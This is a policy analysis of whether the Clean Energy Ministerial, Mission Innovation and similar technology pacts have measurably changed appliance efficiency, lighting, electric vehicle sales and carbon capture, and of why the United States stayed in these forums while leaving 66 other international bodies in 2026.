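The Ministerial raised the number of power plants it promised to avoid before anyone could have tested the promise. By its London meeting in April 2012, it aimed to avoid 650 plants, according to a UK government list of accomplishments. The number came from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, an American research centre, according to a companion UK government fact sheet. The laboratory had estimated what governments could save by cooperating through a single workstream, the Super-efficient Equipment and Appliance Deployment initiative (SEAD).

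The US Department of Energy's *SEAD Fact Sheet* gave another estimate, a preliminary figure for incentive programmes alone. In *SEAD Partners Meet to Accelerate Global Market Transformation*, the appliance-efficiency non-profit CLASP gave a figure for the full potential of efficient appliances.

| Plants avoided by 2030 | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|
| About 300 | Coordinated incentives for lighting, televisions, refrigerators, air conditioners and electronics |
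| More than 500 | All five efficiency initiatives of 2010 |
| More than 650 | Cooperation through SEAD |
| About 1,300 | The whole potential of appliance and equipment efficiency worldwide |

These are all estimates of what could happen, so the increase from 500 to 650 is not progress. It is also a little odd that the 2012 estimate of savings from one initiative is higher than the 2010 estimate for five.

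Nobody can directly count power plants that were never built, so an evaluator would have to compare actual electricity use with an estimate of what it would have been without the programme. There appears to be no published calculation of this kind for the original promise. CLASP's *SEAD Member Economy Recent Achievements* comes closest by projecting savings from the efficiency standards SEAD members have adopted since 2010, but members would have adopted some of those standards anyway.

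### Appliance efficiency

SEAD tried to "push" inefficient appliances off the market with minimum standards and "pull" very efficient ones onto it with incentives and research. Its members set up working groups, wrote toolkits for policymakers and gave awards to the most efficient products. This work saves electricity only if a government uses what it learns to pass a stricter standard, manufacturers comply, and households replace their old appliances.

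In 2024 alone, the standards that the United States adopted between 1987 and 2024 saved 6.5 percent of the country's energy consumption and $105 billion in operating costs, according to *Energy and economic impacts of U.S. federal energy and water conservation standards*. But the first of these standards came 23 years before SEAD. To credit SEAD with any of the savings, an evaluator would need to find a standard that the United States made stricter, or adopted earlier, because of its work with other members.

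In 2021 SEAD and its partners set a goal of doubling the efficiency of four priority products by 2030, and 15 governments signed up. The British evaluation company Itad reviewed the published evidence on 23 international power-sector initiatives in its *Initial assessment of global progress on multilateral power sector commitments* (2024). The reviewers could not assemble evidence of overall progress towards some of the goals, including SEAD's. They also found no data on individual SEAD members, although they thought the IEA's annual efficiency report might supply some.

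Itad warns that missing evidence does not mean nothing has happened. Many secretariats depend on governments that send them little money or information. Even so, a target for 2030 is not much use if outsiders cannot tell in 2024 whether the initiative's members are on course.

SEAD is still active. In mid-2026 it was asking governments to contribute to a database of policies that encourage shifting appliances' electricity use to times of lower demand, according to the Clean Energy Ministerial's *Clean Energy Quarterly* (2026). The database could well help a regulator write such a policy, but any savings would again depend on what the regulator did next.

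### Fourteen billion light bulbs

The Clean Energy Ministerial calls the Global Lighting Challenge "a resounding success". The campaign aimed to roll out 10 billion efficient lighting products, and in 2018, three years after it began, the Ministerial announced that it had reached 14 billion. But that figure is the number of products that governments and companies had committed to, rather than the number rolled out.

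China's commitment to see five billion LED products sold on its domestic market made up more than a third of the total. India committed to nearly one billion. Such a commitment is close to a sales forecast, and a government that expects LEDs to sell well can make it without changing any policy. Governments had good reason to expect strong sales. Buyers wanted LEDs anyway because they are up to 80 percent more efficient than older lights and last up to six times longer. In game theory models, such technologies spread without much help from an agreement.

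Harry Verhaar of Signify, a lighting manufacturer, said that the energy saved was equivalent to the output of 30 medium-sized coal power stations. It is unclear which LEDs he was counting. He also compared the LEDs with the outdated lights they replaced, which probably exaggerates the campaign's effect, because someone whose old bulb failed in 2018 might have bought an LED even without the campaign.

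Sweden is better evidence of influence, because it adapted the campaign into its own national lighting challenge. The Ministerial also claims an indirect effect on EU rules for labelling and product design, but the EU had begun phasing out old-style bulbs in 2009.

The Advanced Cooling Challenge, a similar campaign for air conditioners, also reported promises as results. In 2017 it had 26 commitments and $1.4 billion of investment, which SEforALL's *All Eyes on China at Clean Energy Ministerial* (2017) described as "walking the talk". Eight years later, at the Busan ministerial, India called for a global effort to deploy efficient air conditioners and suggested a new campaign, according to the Clean Energy Ministerial. Even if the earlier commitments were kept, they evidently had not solved the problem.

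### Electric vehicles: who gets the credit?

On sales alone, electric vehicles are the Ministerial's best result. Its EV30@30 campaign, launched in 2017, aimed for a 30 percent sales share by 2030. Electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, reached 25 percent of new car sales worldwide in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026). The IEA's *Quarterly sales of electric cars break records in several key markets* (2026) projects a 29 percent share for 2026. The goal also covered vans, buses and trucks, where progress is slower. Electric models made up 9 percent of truck sales in 2025.

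The IEA records that the campaign ended in 2022, eight years before its target date. Sales kept growing afterwards, so the growth can't have depended on the campaign staying open, though it might have depended on something the campaign did earlier.

EV30@30 belonged to the Electric Vehicles Initiative, one of the original eleven initiatives. Members share data, compare policies and encourage governments to buy electric vehicles for their own fleets. They also set out to build a network of at least 100 cities that exchange advice, with a secretariat run jointly by the IEA and a Chinese organisation, Shanghai International Automobile City. The Ministerial places the initiative "at the vanguard" of the growth in sales and says the world's electric vehicles are on the road "thanks in part" to its leadership. The initiative's contribution is hard to determine because there are at least three other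 explanations for the growth.

The first is Chinese industry. China bought about six in ten of the electric cars sold in 2025 and built nearly three-quarters of them, according to the IEA. It also made over 80 percent of the battery cells. Outside China, electric cars made up only about 13 percent of new sales, going by the IEA's regional totals. China belonged to the campaign, so its sales count towards the goal, but the IEA attributes their rapid growth to intense domestic competition, attractive prices and a wider choice of models. The initiative's purpose in 2010 was to help countries deliver on "their respective electric vehicle deployment targets", so governments were already aiming for growth when they joined.

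Another explanation is cheaper batteries, which are due partly to Chinese industry. In 2025, 70 percent of the fully electric cars sold in China cost less than the average conventional car. Cheap Chinese exports then lowered prices in countries that had no connection with the campaign.

National rules and subsidies may be the easiest influence to see, because governments change them on a known date. European sales barely grew in 2024, then rose by more than 30 percent in 2025 when the EU tightened its carbon dioxide standards for cars. Removing support had the opposite effect:

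- **New Zealand:** sales fell by 70 percent in 2024 after the government scrapped a discount.
- **Canada:** sales fell by more than 30 percent in 2025, partly because a national rebate had ended.
- **United States:** sales in the last quarter of 2025 were 45 percent lower than a year earlier, after tax credits expired. Some buyers had hurried to purchase before the deadline, which makes the fall look steeper.

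The IEA lists all three countries as members of the Electric Vehicles Initiative. Their membership did not protect sales when national support ended.

Comparing countries suggests the same conclusion. The IEA's *UK and seven major companies join campaign for vehicle electrification* lists the campaign's early backers, which include the world leader in electric car sales and some of the large markets slowest to adopt them. The table compares six of these backers with three countries outside the Ministerial.

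| Country | Backed EV30@30 | Electric share of new cars, 2025 | Influences the IEA describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Yes | About 97% | Purchase tax exemption |
| China | Yes | Almost 55% | Competition, low prices, trade-in payments |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Over 33% | Sales targets for carmakers, new subsidy |
| Canada | Yes | 11% | End of national rebate |
| India | Yes | Nearly 4% | More models on sale |
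| Japan | Yes | Under 3% | Carmakers' focus on hybrids, limited charging |
| Viet Nam | No | Nearly 40% | Fee exemption, cheap domestic models |
| Thailand | No | Nearly 25% | Subsidies, tax and import duty relief |
| Türkiye | No | Over 20% | Low registration tax, domestic production |

This comparison is rough, because the three outsiders are among the faster-growing markets and others are further behind, such as Malaysia at about 7 percent. But it shows that a country could reach a high share without the campaign, and that backing the campaign did not guarantee a high share.

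The initiative could still have helped by improving national rules. Suppose a country buys 2 million new cars a year, and a new emission standard raises the electric share from 10 to 15 percent. If advice from other members led the government to introduce the standard one year earlier, the advice accounts for about 100,000 extra electric cars. Crediting the initiative with all 300,000 electric cars sold that year would overstate its effect threefold. If the government would have introduced the standard on the same date anyway, the advice had no effect on sales.

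To choose between these answers, a researcher would have to examine how individual governments wrote their rules and what they took from the initiative. Without that work, "thanks in part" could describe a contribution of almost any size. A small contribution seems more likely than a large one, because sales respond sharply to prices and national policy.

### Comparing participants with non-participants

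No independent evaluation appears to have measured the effect of any of these workstreams on deployment by comparing participants with similar countries outside. Itad assessed progress without a comparison group. In some cases it gave an initiative its best rating partly because of market trends, such as the falling cost of renewable power, that would have continued without the initiative. Tosun and Rinscheid studied participation in the Ministerial's workstreams, not their effect on sales or energy use.

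The closest available comparison is for a different pledge, a declaration from the 2021 UN climate conference. Its signatories aim for all new cars and vans to be zero-emission by 2035 in leading markets and by 2040 elsewhere. *Zero Emission Vehicles Declaration* (Hoppe and Scheewel, 2026) compares sales in countries that signed with sales in countries that did not. Plug-in hybrids do not count as zero-emission here.

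Their figures are slightly more favourable to pledges than the EV30@30 comparison. Between 2021 and 2025, the zero-emission share of sales rose by an average of 2.3 percentage points a year in ten signatories and 2.0 points in ten non-signatories. China, which did not sign, raised its share by 6.8 points a year, faster than any other country in the comparison. Without China, the non-signatories' average falls to 1.4 points.

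The signatories' lead comes from the United Kingdom, France and Türkiye. The other seven signatories averaged only about 1.5 points a year, roughly the same as the non-signatories excluding China. A signatory's ambitious policies may not result from the pledge. Chile, for example, had adopted the same 2035 target in its national strategy a month before it signed. Hoppe and Scheewel conclude that the declaration probably reinforced Chile's commitment, but that the ambition and the policies were mainly domestic. More generally, they think governments signed to send a political signal or to attract electric vehicle manufacturing. Governments with those motives might have promoted electric cars anyway.

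Because countries join workstreams at different times, an evaluation of the Ministerial could reduce this problem by comparing new members with similar countries that had not joined. For SEAD, a researcher could record how strict air conditioner standards were in both groups for several years before and after the members joined. If standards improved by 20 percent among the new members and 15 percent among the others, membership might account for the 5-point difference. The estimate would be credible only if the two groups had been improving at the same rate beforehand and countries did not tend to join just as they were about to tighten their standards.

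### Smart grids and carbon capture

The International Smart Grid Action Network promotes smart grids, which use digital technology to manage electricity supply and demand. It grew from 15 member governments in 2010 to 26 countries plus the European Commission by 2024. It has committed to accelerating the development and deployment of smart grids, but without a numerical target. Itad found evidence of activities and outputs, such as working groups and annual reports, but not of effects on grids. The network surveyed smart grids country by country in 2022 but published only combined results, so readers cannot see which members had made progress.

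That omission matters because a grid takes years to rebuild. A network that has surveyed its members could follow them over that time and look for places that had used its advice. Publishing each country's answers would cost very little.

Carbon capture has been harder to spread, as the models of cooperation would predict for equipment that mainly adds to a plant's costs. In 2010 the Ministerial's carbon capture group agreed to recommend ways to speed up deployment by 2020, and it planned to address financing among other barriers. The group grew from 13 to 17 countries by August 2025. Yet in mid-2026 it was still working with the insurance and oil industries on principles for making projects insurable, according to the Clean Energy Ministerial.

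Members now also take part in a joint campaign with Mission Innovation that aims to store 1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2030. Its outputs in 2025 included a glossary of carbon management terms. Common terms are useful, and so are insurable projects, since a company might not build without insurance. But sharing knowledge does not remove the need for someone to pay for capture equipment.

### What the Missions have produced

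Mission Innovation works at an earlier stage than the Ministerial, so its Missions would not be expected to have changed national energy systems by now. Their second review by the Technical Advisory Group, the forum's expert panel, covers their work in 2024 and was released the following year by Mission Innovation (2025). The panel picked out one output from each:

| Mission | Output |
|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide removal | Competition |
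| Clean hydrogen | Survey report on research priorities |
| Green powered future | Five demonstrations on five continents |
| Integrated biorefineries | Online community network |
| Net-zero industries | Awards |
| Urban transitions | Centre for cities |
| Zero-emission shipping | Report on opportunities |

The demonstrations are the closest of these to deployment. The Green Powered Future Mission aims to show by 2030 that power systems in any climate can run reliably and at reasonable cost on up to 100 percent variable renewable energy, such as wind and solar. A successful demonstration could persuade a grid operator where a report would not. However, Itad found too little published evidence to judge the Mission's overall progress.

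The panel praised the Missions for making "impressive progress" with the resources they had, avoiding duplicated work and acting on the advice in its first review. It also found that they had difficulty evaluating their impact. These findings are hard to reconcile unless progress means producing the planned outputs. Most of the reviewers came from member countries or the European Commission, so the praise is not entirely independent.

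The panel recommended measuring impact by surveying the people who use a Mission's work and looking for third parties who mention its specific role. That would be an improvement, but a third-party mention is weak evidence that a technology became cheaper. The panel's advice to write a "theory of change" may be more useful, because each Mission would have to explain how, for example, an industry award leads to a cleaner steel plant, and evaluators could then check the steps in between.

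The Clean Hydrogen Mission changed its goal after the panel's first review and was still working on new performance indicators at the second. Replacing a badly chosen goal is sensible, but it leaves no single target for judging the Mission over its whole life.

The panel also called funding and staffing a key risk for some Missions, and warned that several depended heavily on one director, who might leave. It suggested appointing deputies, borrowing staff from public institutes, and using student interns and volunteers. The mention of volunteers suggests that resources were thin for programmes that governments had asked to push whole technologies to a tipping point. The Net-Zero Industries Mission won a $175,000 grant from LinkedIn to promote its posts on the site.

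For Mission Innovation as a whole, Gallagher and Myslikova note that installed solar capacity in member countries rose by 265 percent between 2015 and 2020. The members include China, India and the United States, which together install much of the world's solar power, so the total would have risen steeply even without the forum.

### What supporters think the figures miss

Supporters can fairly reply that sales figures are a poor measure of the effects of shared standards, data and personal contacts. If officials learn from another country's mistake, the benefit is a problem that never occurs. The Clean Energy Ministerial credits its Ask an Expert service with helping South Africa avoid common errors in designing a clean energy policy. The service has answered more than 300 requests from 90 countries, island nations and regional organisations since 2011.

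The Ministerial's most detailed example is Brazil. Through a workstream on power systems, Brazilian officials met experts who were dealing with similar problems, and became more confident in their own energy planning. The Ministerial says that Brazil adopted its model of distributed generation, in which many small producers feed the grid, "thanks in part" to this contact. Greater confidence is a plausible benefit that sales figures would not capture. But this is the Ministerial's own account, and it does not establish what Brazil would have done alone.

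Shared data may be the strongest part of the supporters' case. The *Global EV Outlook*, which the IEA publishes with the Electric Vehicles Initiative, lets any government compare its policies and sales with those of other countries. Most of the evidence against giving the initiative much credit for electric cars also comes from this report. Because governments outside the initiative can use the data too, comparing members with non-members would miss this benefit and could underestimate what the initiative achieved.

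Some of the Ministerial's own claims go well beyond this modest case. Three countries had hydrogen strategies before its Hydrogen Initiative began. By about 2023, 17 governments had one and 20 more were preparing one. The Ministerial describes the "net impact" as an expected sixfold growth in low-emission hydrogen, to 10 percent of the world's final energy use by 2050. But the strategies are only plans, and the growth is a forecast that depends on companies finding customers for an expensive fuel.

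The better argument for the programmes is that they are cheap. If a workstream takes a few officials' time and one piece of its advice brings a good efficiency standard forward by a year, it has probably paid for itself. That could be true even if the effect is far too small to detect in global sales. The Technical Advisory Group has proposed comparing each Mission's impact with its resources. This would be a reasonable test of the argument, but the Missions first need to find a way to measure impact.

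## Which bodies the United States left and which it stayed in

The United States has withdrawn from the Paris Agreement twice and stayed in the Clean Energy Ministerial both times. This is the most direct test of whether a technical forum can survive when a leading member turns against climate policy. But it tests only whether the forum survives, because governments can keep attending after abandoning a forum's main promise, as most of Mission Innovation's members did when they dropped the doubling goal.

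### Beijing, five days after the announcement

President Trump announced the first withdrawal on 1 June 2017. The Ministerial's eighth meeting opened in Beijing on 6 June, alongside Mission Innovation's second, and the US energy secretary, Rick Perry, attended. Despite the new American position, the programme promoted clean energy. According to the Clean Energy Ministerial, the organisers wanted to celebrate the technology's falling cost and growing use, and they put on a 4,300-square-metre exhibition of electric vehicles, smart grids and renewable energy equipment.

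Perry's trip shows little on its own, because governments prepare these meetings months ahead and cancelling at five days' notice would have been awkward. At the 2018 meeting in Copenhagen, the United States, Canada and Japan launched NICE Future, a workstream on nuclear energy, which the administration already wanted to promote. The launch is more telling than Perry's trip because politeness did not require the administration to start anything new. NICE Future also outlasted that administration, and its leaders took part in the Clean Energy Ministerial's officials' meeting in Brussels in June 2026.

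The United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect in November 2020, and President Biden brought the country back in within a month of taking office. American climate policy had changed direction twice in five years, but the country stayed in the Clean Energy Ministerial throughout and hosted its 2022 meeting in Pittsburgh.

### Two American workstreams in Busan

Trump ordered a second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and it took effect a year later. The withdrawal was still pending when ministers met in Busan in August 2025. At that meeting, the United States launched two workstreams, with Saudi Arabia as a partner in both.

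Fueling Lives, whose third founder is India, aims to give more people access to cooking fuels such as ethanol and liquefied petroleum gas (LPG) by helping to get the necessary infrastructure built. LPG is a fossil fuel that comes from oil refining and natural gas processing. It counts as "clean" mainly because it is a large improvement on the wood, charcoal, dung and similar fuels that about two billion people still cook with. Smoke from those fuels in the home kills millions of people a year. Replacing them with LPG may also help the climate, since open fires waste fuel and produce soot, but a country that builds an LPG network may find it harder to switch to electric cooking later.

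GeoFuture, an initiative with Japan, covers geothermal energy. It focuses on next-generation methods, which can reach heat in places without natural reservoirs of hot water, and shares knowledge about geothermal heat pumps. Geothermal energy is low-carbon, but it also suits the American oil and gas industry, whose drilling methods it borrows. The Clean Energy Ministerial says the initiative will draw on "extractive industry expertise".

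The other members pursued their own topics at the same meeting. The European Union, China, India, Brazil, Finland, Spain and Norway endorsed a declaration on sustainable lifestyles, but the United States did not. Canada started a discussion about clean transport. Regulators met under a campaign with "Accelerated Decarbonisation" in its name. None of this required a compromise, because three governments can start an initiative without the approval of the rest. The United States therefore did not need to persuade the European Union that LPG was clean.

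### The list of 66

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies, 31 of them part of the UN. The order followed a review of every intergovernmental organisation that the United States belonged to and supported. Neither the Clean Energy Ministerial nor Mission Innovation is on the full list in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026).

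Trump ordered the United States to leave many bodies related to the Clean Energy Ministerial and Mission Innovation. They include the UN climate convention, the parent treaty of the Paris Agreement, and the UN's panel of climate scientists. He also ordered withdrawal from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), which advises governments on renewables and collects data, and the International Solar Alliance, which India and France set up to spread solar power. IRENA and the Alliance do technical work and set no limits on emissions, so technical work does not protect a body from US withdrawal. The same list includes study groups on cotton and on lead and zinc, and a forum of European highway laboratories.

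| Body | Legal basis | Main work | American decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement | Treaty | National climate plans | Left in 2020, rejoined in 2021, left again in 2026 |
| UN climate convention | Treaty | Climate negotiations | Withdrawal ordered |
| IRENA | Treaty, with compulsory dues | Renewable energy advice and data | Withdrawal ordered |
| International Solar Alliance | Treaty, with voluntary contributions | Solar power | Withdrawal ordered |
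| 24/7 Carbon-Free Energy Compact | Voluntary pledge | Round-the-clock clean electricity | Withdrawal ordered |
| International Energy Forum | Charter | Oil and gas dialogue and data | Withdrawal ordered, return announced nine months later |
| International Energy Agency (IEA) | Treaty, with compulsory dues | Energy security, data and analysis | Stayed, but threatened to leave |
| Clean Energy Ministerial | Non-binding framework | Deployment | Stayed |
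| Mission Innovation | Non-binding statements | Research | Not on the list |

The official reasons are too broad to explain individual choices. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) says the 66 bodies no longer served American interests. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called them redundant, mismanaged, ineffective or at odds with American priorities, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL, 2026). An unsympathetic reviewer could have applied at least one of these criticisms to the Ministerial.

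The Ministerial's absence from the list is unlikely to be an oversight. The Energy Department had put its name to two of the Ministerial's initiatives less than five months earlier, and the reviewers evidently looked at some very obscure organisations. The Ministerial may still be added, since Trump wrote that his review of further findings "remains ongoing".

### Still on the committee

In July 2026 the Clean Energy Ministerial still listed both American and Chinese officials on its steering committee. William Schirano, a deputy assistant secretary at the Energy Department, represented the United States, and Wang Xiao of the science ministry represented China. The two governments rarely sit on a small committee together to discuss energy technology, although the list doesn't show how often either official attended. The page is also partly out of date, since it lists the Korean co-chair under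 a ministry created in October 2025 but the British member under a department that closed in 2023.

American participation in Mission Innovation is less certain. The United States entered the second phase in 2021, and the membership later reached 24. SolarQuarter's *International Energy Agency to Host Mission Innovation Secretariat at Paris Headquarters* (2026) still gave that total in January 2026, so the United States could have left by then only if another government had replaced it unannounced. But Mission Innovation's own list has one fewer member, and no public announcement appears to explain the difference. The United States was therefore probably a member at the start of 2026, but it is unclear whether it still is. It has launched nothing in Mission Innovation comparable to its two workstreams in the Ministerial.

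### Riyadh, October 2026

Both forums held their 2026 meetings in Riyadh, during a week of energy events centred on the World Petroleum Congress. The meetings were under way when the congress opened on 12 October, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مؤتمر الطاقة العالمي ينطلق اليوم في الرياض بجلسات وزارية وتوقيع اتفاقيات* (2026). Attacks had recently damaged civilian infrastructure in Saudi Arabia, which made conditions difficult.

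It is hard to say who attended the Clean Energy Ministerial. A week earlier, the Saudi newspaper Al-Madina reported that more than 70 ministers had confirmed, but this number covers the whole week, which also included a council of Arab electricity ministers and the International Energy Forum. It doesn't show how many came to the Ministerial or whether any were American.

The best evidence of an American presence comes from the International Energy Forum, where governments of oil-producing and oil-consuming countries discuss the market. It met in Riyadh on 11 October, its first ministerial meeting since 2018. The United States announced there that it would rejoin, as 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *産油国と消費国の閣僚会合、8年ぶりにリヤドで 米国がIEF復帰を表明 日本は「結節点」を掲げる*. American officials probably also took part in the clean energy meetings that week, but this is an inference, because some governments joined the oil forum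 only online, as Japan's minister did.

Results are just as scarce. At the June meeting in Brussels, officials discussed several launches for Riyadh, including campaigns on cleaner transport and efficient air conditioners, and a briefing on power investment with the World Economic Forum. Al-Eqtisadiah's *الرياض تعزز موقعها في مشهد الطاقة العالمي وبناء الشراكات* (2026), published on 14 October, covers the oil forum's discussions and eleven agreements that Saudi organisations signed during the week, but reports no outcome from either clean energy forum. The host country's business press was likely to favour Saudi deals, but a meeting of energy ministers from most of the world's largest economies still seems to have attracted very little notice.

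### A threat to the landlord

Germany and the IEA will host the next joint meeting in Paris in 2027. The IEA's role matters because the United States has threatened to leave the agency.

The threat came in February 2026, at a meeting of the IEA's ministers. Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, wanted the agency to stop working towards net zero, the point at which no more greenhouse gases enter the atmosphere than are removed, and return to its original job of protecting energy supplies. He promised to use "all the pressure we have" to achieve this within "the next year or so", Black Belt News Network reported. But ministers from 54 countries reaffirmed their support for the clean energy transition, according to Down To Earth's *IEA ministers expand critical minerals mandate, deepen global partnerships* (2026). They also expanded the agency's work on critical minerals, the metals that batteries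 and electronics depend on.

The IEA already housed the Ministerial's secretariat, and in January 2026 it agreed to house Mission Innovation's as well. This saves money and puts the staff close to the agency's analysts. It also ties both forums to an organisation with compulsory dues and a public position on net zero, both of which the forums had avoided. Wright's deadline falls at about the time of the Paris meetings. If the United States left the agency, it could in principle remain in both forums, since China, India and Brazil take part without being full IEA members. But its ministers would then have to attend a meeting hosted by the agency it had just left.

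### Why these bodies and not the others?

The absence of a treaty poorly explains which bodies the United States stayed in. The list of 66 it left includes the 24/7 Carbon-Free Energy Compact, which is only a pledge that governments and companies can sign, and the Freedom Online Coalition, an informal group of governments that supports internet freedom. The United States has so far stayed in the IEA, which rests on a treaty.

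Low cost explains more, since contributions to the Ministerial are voluntary. The administration described the 66 bodies as "wasteful, ineffective, and harmful" (quoted in Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations*, 2026), and a nearly free forum is hard to call wasteful. But contributions to the International Solar Alliance are also voluntary, and the United States left it. A government gives up little by staying in such a body or by leaving it. Low cost also does not explain why the United States volunteered for extra work in Copenhagen and Busan.

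The freedom to choose topics fits those launches better. A member that dislikes solar power can't do much with the International Solar Alliance, but in the Ministerial it can find two partners and start work on nuclear energy. Control over the work seems to have mattered at least as much as its subject. IRENA coordinates an alliance of countries on geothermal energy, so the United States could have pursued that interest there. Instead it started its own workstream and left IRENA a few months later. The administration was also willing to work with other governments in the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, when the United States held the presidency and could set the theme. In September 2026 it hosted the group's energy ministers for what it called the "Energy Abundance Ministerial", according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances U.S. Energy Priorities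 at G20 Energy Abundance Ministerial* (2026).

Commercial interest helps to explain which topics the United States chose. Fueling Lives brings together the United States, which is the world's largest exporter of LPG, Saudi Arabia, another large exporter, and India, which imports much of the LPG that its households use. In Riyadh, Saudi Arabia's Oil Demand Sustainability Programme signed an agreement on clean cooking and fuel infrastructure with Sierra Leone's energy ministry and an American foundation, Al-Eqtisadiah reported. The programme aims to keep up demand for oil, which gives it a reason to count LPG as clean.

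The choice may also partly reflect Wright's own interests. Before joining the government he ran Liberty Energy, an oilfield services company that invested in a geothermal developer and set up a foundation to promote LPG for cooking in Africa. GeoFuture and Fueling Lives closely match these two interests. If both depend on him, a new energy secretary could let them lapse without any change in national policy. GeoFuture was active in June 2026, when its leaders joined the session on power investment in Brussels. The Clean Energy Ministerial's account of that meeting does not mention Fueling Lives.

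The International Energy Forum is the hardest case for any of these explanations. It deals with oil and gas and asks nobody to cut emissions, so an administration that favours fossil fuels would seem to have had good reason to stay. Perhaps the reviewers considered it redundant, since the IEA also collects oil data. By October, conflict in the Middle East had disrupted oil supplies, and on 2 October the G7 countries agreed to release emergency stocks together. According to 春夏冬, the United States cited the forum's neutrality and data when it announced its return. The forum had offered both in January, but Washington now needed them more.

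This makes interest, broadly understood, the most plausible explanation. The United States appears to stay where it can pursue something it already wants, and flexible rules make that easier. But with so few bodies to compare, almost any explanation can be made to fit by adding an exception, and "interest" is broad enough to cover whatever a government does. The IEA may provide a better test. If the agency keeps its work on net zero and the United States still stays, access to energy data and emergency oil stocks probably matters more to it than the dispute over the agency's agenda. If it leaves the IEA but keeps working in the Ministerial, that would suggest it cares most about control over topics.

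### What the members paid to keep everyone in

The Ministerial kept the United States partly by allowing a broader definition of "clean energy". How much the other members gave up is debatable. Workstreams on electric vehicles, hydrogen and efficient appliances were still running in mid-2026, and the members were planning more work on transport. As far as the public record shows, the American initiatives added to this programme without displacing any of it.

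The stretching began before 2025. The eleven initiatives of 2010 included one on carbon capture, which can extend the life of coal and gas plants, and one on solar lanterns. Clean cooking is a reasonable successor to the lantern programme, but the lanterns replaced a fossil fuel, kerosene, whereas Fueling Lives would expand the use of one.

In Busan, the Ministerial met during the same week as a climate industry exhibition. Fourteen months later in Riyadh, it met during the same week as a petroleum congress. The change reflects the host more than the forum, and the 2027 meeting in Paris will probably have a different setting again. Saudi Arabia also continues to promote its clean cooking partnerships, which are the subject of Euronews' *From Commitment to Action* (2026), an advertising feature published in December.

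The larger loss could be the work that the United States has stopped doing, which launch announcements would not reveal. For example, American laboratories and officials supplied much of the analysis behind the appliance programme. If they now spend their time on LPG, the other members would still have a full list of workstreams but less expertise in some of them. Detecting this would require comparing the number of American staff on each workstream before and after January 2025, because counting initiatives or participating governments would not show it.

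Accommodation has a practical benefit. Because the United States never left the Ministerial after 2017, it could host the 2022 meeting without rejoining first, and officials who had kept in touch could continue their work. This advantage is limited, however, since Biden needed only a month to bring the United States back into the Paris Agreement.

### The countries that stayed in everything

The comparison between Paris and the Ministerial looks less impressive once it includes other governments. Of the 195 parties to the Paris Agreement, only the United States has left. One message from the IEA's innovation forum in 2026 was to celebrate the 190 countries that had reaffirmed the agreement, according to IEAGHG's *Energy Innovation Takes Centre Stage in Paris* (2026). The treaty is still in force for nearly every government in the world, so the technical forums have not outlasted it for them.

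The Ministerial still counts Russia as a member, more than four years after Russia invaded Ukraine. In February 2026 the IEA's ministers reaffirmed their "unwavering support for Ukraine" (IEA, 2026), yet many of the same governments sit alongside Russia in the Ministerial, whose secretariat works from the IEA's offices. Russia's membership is mainly evidence that nobody has made the effort to remove it. It is weak evidence that technical cooperation can survive a war, because Russia had joined none of the workstreams when the forum began, and it has stayed in the Paris Agreement too.

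Canada is the only other clear case of a government abandoning an emission pledge, in its case Kyoto's binding cap, while staying in the Ministerial. Members of the Paris Agreement write their own plans, so its power to compel them is closer to the Ministerial's than to Kyoto's. That may be why almost every member has stayed in both.

Unlike the United States, Mexico and Indonesia stayed in the Paris Agreement but did not join Mission Innovation's second phase. Mission Innovation thus lost 8 percent of its 25 members in 2021, while Paris has since lost half a percent of its parties. Neither country's departure drew much comment, and a research forum can replace two small contributors more easily than a climate treaty can replace the United States. But both countries' membership in the treaty has outlasted their membership in the forum.

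## Other energy technology pacts that lasted or ended

The Clean Energy Ministerial and Mission Innovation are both still running, so explaining why a technology pact ends requires comparing them with one that closed. The Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate closed after five years. Like the Ministerial, it had American leadership, included China and India, and set no emission limits. *Climate Clubs and Global Decarbonization* (Yu 2019) gives the fullest comparison of the Partnership and the Ministerial.

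### The Asia-Pacific Partnership

Australia, China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States launched the Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate in Sydney on 12 January 2006, and Canada joined the following year. Under its charter, the partnership was voluntary and not legally binding. Companies and officials worked in eight task forces covering aluminium, buildings and appliances, cement, coal mining, steel, cleaner fossil energy, power generation and renewables.

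The Partnership was political from the start. The United States and Australia had both refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, and Robert Zoellick, then the US deputy secretary of state, called the technology-based approach a "better way". Japan, China and others wanted less confrontation, so the members promised in their founding statement that the Partnership would "complement, but not replace" Kyoto. An Australian government research bureau estimated that the Partnership's technologies could make global emissions in 2050 about 23 percent lower than they would otherwise be, but that emissions would still more than double.

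By 2009 the members had approved 175 projects and committed about $200 million, including $65 million from the United States. That is little more than $1 million per project. Only 5 percent of the first projects involved research, demonstration or deployment, according to a count that Yu cites, and most of the rest collected and shared information. One exception was an oxy-fuel trial at a coal plant in Queensland, where work began in November 2008, according to the Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate.

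The cement task force was more typical. Its "centre of excellence" attracted over 1,500 researchers and engineers to training and workshops, but closed without filling the gaps in industry data. Nobody checked afterwards whether the companies had become better at measuring their energy use. Japanese experts also advised cement factories in China and India, which may well have saved some fuel.

Companies liked the Partnership, and in a 2011 survey, 88 percent of respondents said they would continue successful projects without it. The United States ended the Partnership in April of that year anyway, leaving many projects unfinished.

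Some of the work continued when the power, steel and cement task forces moved into the Global Superior Energy Performance Partnership, one of the Ministerial's eleven original initiatives. Members of its steel group agreed to build on the old task force. But China did not join the new initiative, so the work on steel and cement went on without the world's largest producer of both.

### Why one ended and the other grew

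Yu's framework comes from the political scientists Steven Bernstein and Matthew Hoffmann, who ask how a small programme can change a much larger system. They look for three mechanisms:

- **Normalisation:** a new practice becomes ordinary.
- **Capacity building:** people gain money, skills or information that they can use.
- **Coalition building:** enough people benefit from the programme to defend it.

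If these work, the programme may grow, inspire copies or become entrenched, meaning that it is costly to undo.

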